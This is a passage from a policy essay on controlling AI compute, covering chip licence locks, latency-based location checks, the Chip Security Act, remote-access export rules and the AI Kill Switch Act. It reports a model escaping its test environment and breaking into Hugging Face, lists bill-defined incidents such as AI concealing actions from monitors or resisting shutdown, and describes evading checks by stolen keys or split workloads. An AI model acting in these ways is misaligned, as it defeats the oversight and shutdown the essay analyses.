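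Smuggling cases continue to appear. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports. A licence lock might deter future smuggling, but it would not affect chips already smuggled.

Hardware locks also leave chips from other manufacturers uncovered. Ansari finds that experts disagree about how advanced China's chip industry is. By one assessment it is generations behind in important areas, while by another some Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs. The survey also cites a mathematical model in which very strict export controls backfire by encouraging the rival country to develop its own chips faster. A lock that foreign customers dislike could have a similar effect, and the chips they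 bought instead would not contain the lock.

Ordinary hardware matters because anyone can download open-weight models, and nobody can recall or correct the files after release. Someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further. This typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to Ansari. For a model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 1% is 10<sup>23</sup>. The engineer's 64 chips, if they were H100s running at 40% of their top speed, could do that in about six and a half weeks, and so could 64 unlocked chips bought second-hand.

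If regulators extended hardware locks to smaller machines, they would be locking computers that people use for many other purposes. Ansari cites research which found that a limit low enough to stop attacks by small models would also disrupt a great deal of academic and business work. Hardware locks are therefore better for controlling the training and large-scale use of the most advanced models than for controlling what people do with older ones.

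### Checking where a chip is

Regulators can use timed messages to learn where a chip is, even if they cannot lock it. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce (a number used only once), the chip signs and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer.

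A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one does not prove that it is far away, because the network may just be busy. The test also cannot follow borders closely, because a circle of 300 kilometres around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

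Relaying the messages from a distant chip would not fool the server, because the relay adds to the delay. But someone who stole the chip's private key could use it in a small computer near the server to answer promptly while the chip worked in another country. Location checks therefore depend on the same kind of protected key that WireTap and TEE.fail extracted from processors. They also don't show who is operating the chips, so they would not detect the engineer's colleague using her account.

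### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in the US Congress in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). In June, Huizenga proposed adding a similar text to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

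Under the amendment, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had illegally diverted a chip. It could be a location check of the kind described above, a periodic audit, or a statement from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The department would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

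The amendment is much weaker than a licensing lock. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area. It does not apply to chips inside the United States. The expected workload is small. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the official cost estimate for the committee's version, assumes ten extra employees and $12 million of spending from 2026 to 2031.

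Chip companies and supporters of the bill disagree about whether location checks are ready. SIA (2026), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a letter, CCIA and other trade associations asked Congress to have NIST and industry experts evaluate the technology before making it compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that working prototypes already exist on H100 chips. It also quoted Nvidia's description of software location checks as "technically feasible to develop".

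Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips and who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters in 2025 also said the technology was available. The industry is divided over the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter from six companies that expect the checks to speed up export approvals and increase sales.

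The evidence suggests that companies can build a location check, as the bill's supporters say. There is much less evidence on whether the check would withstand a determined smuggler, because a prototype on a cooperative owner's chip does not test its resistance to tampering. The industry's objection to compulsory on-chip technology is also weaker against a text that accepts audits and signed statements instead.

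Those alternatives have problems too. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the committee's version requires audits to be periodic but not random, so an owner could prepare for them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also notes that the deadline for the first mechanisms is now a year, up from 180 days in the original, and that stronger ones might not become compulsory until about four years after the bill becomes law.

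The Chip Security Act is now close to passing as part of the defence bill. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December, that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it the same week. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's contents.

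Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. He described a similar plan to Reuters in 2025, in which chips would not start up unless they were licensed under export controls. The 2025 plan concerned where a chip may be used, and neither account mentions a test or an identity check for the person using it.

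### Renting chips from abroad

A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia instead of smuggling one. The chip passes every location check because it stays in its approved data centre while the customer uses it over the internet. A US rule meant to close this gap came into force on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export control bureau says the rule brings controls on remote access closer to those on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

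Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also requires licences for sending such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers with a US parent company.

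"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The engineer's 64 chips total less than a tenth of that, so this part of the rule would not stop her from renting them for the weekend even if she worked for a Chinese company.

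A larger customer might stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several unconnected providers, since the rule adds up computing only across data centres that are linked and run as a single system. Ansari describes the same tactic with large training runs and compares it to splitting a bank deposit to avoid a reporting rule. In one model by RAND researchers, a developer could disguise the training of BLOOM, a large language model, as 58 smaller jobs. Providers would have to share information about their customers to detect such splitting.

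Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or risk restrictions on future exports. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, says the defence bill would go further by writing a licence requirement for remote access into law.

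The rule depends on knowing who owns the customer, which a front company can conceal. A provider would have to check the company's name and also investigate its shareholders. An operator licence would add the name of the person at the keyboard, but that person may hold a valid licence and still work for an owner the provider has never identified.

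## Who would hold the switch, and how could it be misused?

In the weekend run, a regulator decides to stop the engineer's chips. Her employer could make that decision instead, or the company that developed the model, the company that made the chips, or several governments acting together. They know different things about a run, and some can stop far more than others:

| Holder of the switch | What it could see | What it could stop | Who could overrule it |
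|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's employer | The operator, the task and the model's logs | Runs on its own machines and accounts | A court or a regulator |
| The AI company | Requests to the models it hosts | Those models, for one customer or for everyone | A court or a regulator |
| The chip maker | Chip numbers and, with attestation, the software on each chip | Every locked chip that accepts its key, in any country | A court or its home government |
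| A national regulator | Licences, authorisations and whatever companies must report | Locked chips that accept its key, and companies within its reach | A court or the legislature |
| A group of states | What members report and inspectors find | Locked chips that accept the group's signatures | Its members, or a court if a treaty created one |

The employer knows the most about the run. It can read the logs, ask the engineer what she intended and unplug the rack within minutes. But stopping work costs it money, and it may have ordered the dangerous run itself. The chip maker could halt work at thousands of companies without knowing what any of them were doing, and it might be tempted to use the switch on a customer who paid late.

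An AI company is well placed to hold the switch when it hosts the model, because it sees what customers ask for and can suspend a single account. But the model on the engineer's rack runs on her employer's chips, and its developer may have no connection to it. A regulator can act against an unwilling owner but depends on other people to report the problem. If a group of states held the switch, it would be harder for any one government to misuse, but the group would be slower to act.

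The main American proposals divide the work. A government official would order the shutdown, and the AI company would carry it out.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would give this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

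The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. Its duties apply to any company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an online or similar service, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary would have to update these definitions within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could soon change.

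These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of four things happening outside structured testing:

- Someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
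- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own model files.

After such an incident, the Secretary could order the company to take proportionate action. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and would act through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The company would then preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would check its compliance by audit or inspection and report the incident to Congress.

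The bill also describes milder steps, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to an older version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the ability to slow a model as a requirement, but the bill only obliges the Secretary to consider requiring it when writing the rules.

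A company that objected to the order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force throughout. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

Penalties could reach $2 million a day for an ordinary violation and $20 million a day for a violation of the emergency provisions. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so violating the emergency provisions for one day could cost it two weeks of that revenue. A company with AI revenue of $50 billion a year earns about $137 million a day and might accept losing 15% of that to stay ahead of a competitor, although the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

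The bill does not require chip changes, operator licences or identity checks. It refers to the "operator" of an AI system without defining the word. It would probably not help with the weekend run. The drug company does not offer the model to outsiders, so the bill would not cover it. The model's developer might be large enough to be covered, but it could not obey an order to stop a copy it did not control.

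In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it. Feldgoise and colleagues point to two other recent proposals to require kill switches, Senate bill 5417 and a bill from Representative Kean.

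### California's proposed shutdown power

California has moved in the same direction. On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not itself require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Five days later, Newsom named four advisers, who were also to consider placing independent inspectors inside AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

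The resulting report came out on 18 November. It recommends that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refused to contain its own system. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut them down, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

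The report also suggests that state officials, not AI companies, might choose the auditors who test a model. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluator METR, told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies that hire them. That pressure could affect a shutdown decision, because an official who must decide within an hour will rely on whatever the auditors have already found.

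These recommendations are not yet law. California's legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The argument for a government switch

Lieu's office argues that no rule currently requires developers of powerful models to be able to intervene when one misbehaves. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the sponsors announced their bill days after OpenAI disclosed that a model had gone rogue during a security test. The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

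Their better argument comes from the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June. In an opinion article, Lieu writes that officials had to improvise with "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies", with no set thresholds and no option between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". A law could at least establish when the government may take a model off the market, what else it should try and how a company can object.

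Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares a kill switch to the brakes that let a car go fast. He expects developers who can monitor and stop their AI agents to release products sooner and win more customers. If he is right, companies already have a commercial reason to build these controls, so the law's main effect would be to let the government order their use.

Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut down powerful AI. Voters could support that ability without trusting a particular official to use it, and most of the objections are about the official.

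### When could officials use it, and on what?

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when its use would be justified. H.R. 9917 identifies fairly precisely which official would trigger the switch, but it is much less clear about when that would be justified, as the two incidents its sponsors cite show.

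OpenAI's model went rogue during a security test, and the bill excludes anything that happens in structured testing. The bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment. The government could therefore argue that the exclusion ended when the model got out of that environment, while OpenAI could reply that the test was still running. A court might need weeks to settle this.

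In Anthropic's case, officials had concluded that the models' safeguards were too weak to prevent catastrophic cyberattacks. Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after a covered incident, and weak safeguards do not count as one. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to both cases, but the government might have to use export law again in a case like Anthropic's.

In other respects the bill is very broad, because it sets no minimum level of harm for a loss-of-control scenario. An AI agent that was asked to tidy a calendar and began deleting old emails could count, since it would be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill requires any action to be proportionate, which should prevent a shutdown over a few emails, but companies would have to trust the Secretary to judge what is proportionate.

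Lawmakers could narrow the conditions for a shutdown, for instance to cases where an AI system had entered outside computers without permission or caused a specified amount of damage. A court could check either condition. But a damage threshold would allow a shutdown only after the damage was done. A rule that required clear evidence would work worst against a model that hid what it was doing, which is one of the dangers the bill is meant to cover.

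### Political pressure and the right to appeal

The Secretary can order a shutdown only after an incident, and the bill requires consultation and a proportionate response. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026), a commentary for the conservative website Townhall, therefore overstates the Secretary's freedom in warning that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". But all the officials involved serve the same president, no judge has to agree beforehand, and the order has no expiry date.

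Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense shows how a government could use a security power to pressure a company. The department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to remove contract terms that barred the military from using its models for mass surveillance within the United States and for fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge temporarily blocked the label, according to Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. California then gave its chief information security officer the power to let state agencies keep working with a company if the state found such a label improper. Courts and other governments can therefore limit abuse, though here they acted only after the department had applied the label.

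Even a successful appeal could come too late for a short run. Suppose the bill's procedure applied to the engineer's employer, and the regulator stopped the chips at noon on Sunday. If the company objected at once, the regulator would have until noon on Friday to reply, but the run was due to finish on Monday morning. If the company won, it would still have lost the weekend's work, and the bill offers no compensation.

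The bill also allows only the company that receives the order to appeal it. A hospital that used the model might get a warning, but it would have no right of its own to ask the Secretary to reconsider.

One improvement would be for every order to expire after three days unless a judge confirmed it. The government would then have to justify each order, instead of waiting for the company to sue. The judge would still depend heavily on technical evidence from the government, some of it secret.

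A dead-man's switch would create another gap, because the regulator could stop a chip by not renewing its authorisation, without issuing an order. The owner would then have no order to appeal against. The law would need to treat each refused or missed renewal as an order and require the regulator to give a reason.

Published logs could help to enforce this. The regulator would list every shutdown and refused renewal, with the time, the legal grounds and the number of chips. If some details had to stay secret at first, it could publish a hash of the full record immediately and the record itself later, so that outsiders could detect any changes. Journalists could then check whether a government's critics lost their licences more often than its supporters. But a log would not restart chips that had been shut down unfairly, and a pattern of bias would become visible only after many decisions.

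H.R. 9917 provides less openness than this. Its report to Congress has no deadline, and the bill exempts companies' nonpublic information from freedom of information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets, but it could also hide the evidence behind a bad decision.

### When the wrong person uses the switch

In 2010 more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars would not start or that their horns would not stop. The dealer that sold the cars had fitted each one with a device for disabling it remotely if the buyer fell behind on payments. The dealer had closed the account of an employee who lost his job, but police said that he logged in with a colleague's account and went down the list of customers, triggering the devices.

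Remote locks have also worked as intended. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, in occupied Ukraine. CNN reported that the thieves moved some of it to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away, but could not start it because it had been locked remotely. Such a lock also makes the lawful owner dependent on whoever controls it.

A switch for AI chips would be a more valuable target than a car dealer's website. A criminal could demand a ransom to leave a bank's chips on, and an enemy state could try to stop a whole country's AI at the start of a war. With a dead-man's switch, neither would need to steal a key, because they could keep the licensing service offline until everyone's spare licences ran out.

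Shared control would limit the damage from a stolen account. One official might be allowed to stop a single run, while an order affecting more than 1,000 chips would need signatures from three separate offices. The extra signatures would slow a large emergency shutdown. The regulator would also need to cap the total number of chips one official could stop in a day, or a thief could avoid the signature rule by sending hundreds of small orders.

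A chip can require several signatures on a stop order, but a dead-man's switch stops the chip when its licence is not renewed, so there is no order to sign. To keep one failed or captured office from stopping every chip, several offices would each need the power to renew licences alone. A dangerous run could then continue until all of them refused to renew.

### Nvidia, China and the H20

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). He argued that a permanent switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He accepted features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls them. Nvidia's Sentry fits this position, since the servers' owner controls it.

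Reber's argument is strongest against a hidden channel through which an outsider could send commands to a chip. A lock that only counts down and accepts signed licences gives nobody access to the owner's data, so calling it a backdoor is misleading. The chip would still depend on a key its owner did not hold, and on a regulator that could stop signing licences.

Reber was writing a few days after China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to stay within US export limits. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks and noted that American politicians wanted tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied there was a backdoor, and the regulator published no proof of one. Even so, Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

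China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so its reaction is weak evidence about the H20's security. It is better evidence of how a licensing lock would affect sales. Nvidia lost business over a kill switch that it said did not exist, and a licensing law would require it to tell customers that its chips had one. This may be partly why the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch.

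Friendly countries would also have reason to worry. Customers abroad had no say in the June decision that took Anthropic's models offline. Locked chips would extend that dependence to models that a foreign hospital ran in its own building, on hardware it had bought. If an American regulator stopped renewing the hospital's licences during a trade dispute, the hospital would need an alternative before its allowance ran out.

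Governments could share control by giving each country its own key, but no arrangement of keys can let every country stop other countries' chips while protecting its own from being stopped. Petrie recommends different keys for different batches of chips, so chips sold in Japan could accept licences from a Japanese regulator. That would protect Japanese hospitals from decisions made by the US government. But the United States could no longer stop a dangerous run in Japan, and a smuggler could take those chips anywhere the Japanese regulator's licences were easy to obtain. Joint signing would restore some American influence, but the governments could deadlock.

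### A record of who uses AI

A scheme that holds operators responsible must keep their signed authorisations, which link a named person to a model and a task. If 10,000 operators each signed four authorisations a week, the licence issuer would collect about two million such records a year.

Those records could reveal a drug company's research before it applied for a patent, or show that a newspaper had started analysing a large set of leaked documents. Police investigating one incident could search everyone's history. Some people would avoid lawful but sensitive work if they knew a government office kept a permanent list of it.

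H.R. 9917 would not create a register of this kind, but it would require companies to be able to suspend any account or user that the Secretary identified as a risk, including a risk of breaking the company's own terms of service. After a covered incident, an emergency order could include such a suspension. Even without a licensing system, officials could therefore single out a person, and that person, like the hospital, would have no right under the bill to petition the Secretary.

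An operator licensing scheme could protect engineers' privacy by dividing their information between two bodies. The licensing body would know each engineer's name and give her a new numbered certificate every month. The office that issued chip licences would see only the number, and would need a court order to learn whose it was. Someone who broke into one office would get only half of the information.

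This would work best for operators at large companies. If the engineer's employer had only three licensed operators, the company's name and the time of the run might identify her. The two bodies could also compare their files in secret. A public count of court orders would not reveal these comparisons, because officials who broke the rule would not report themselves.

The issuer could also delete old records, perhaps after a year. That would leave less for a thief to steal, but investigators would have no records to consult if they discovered a misuse 18 months after it happened. An agency also has to know what data it holds before it can delete it, and the US personnel office did not know this before its 2015 breach.
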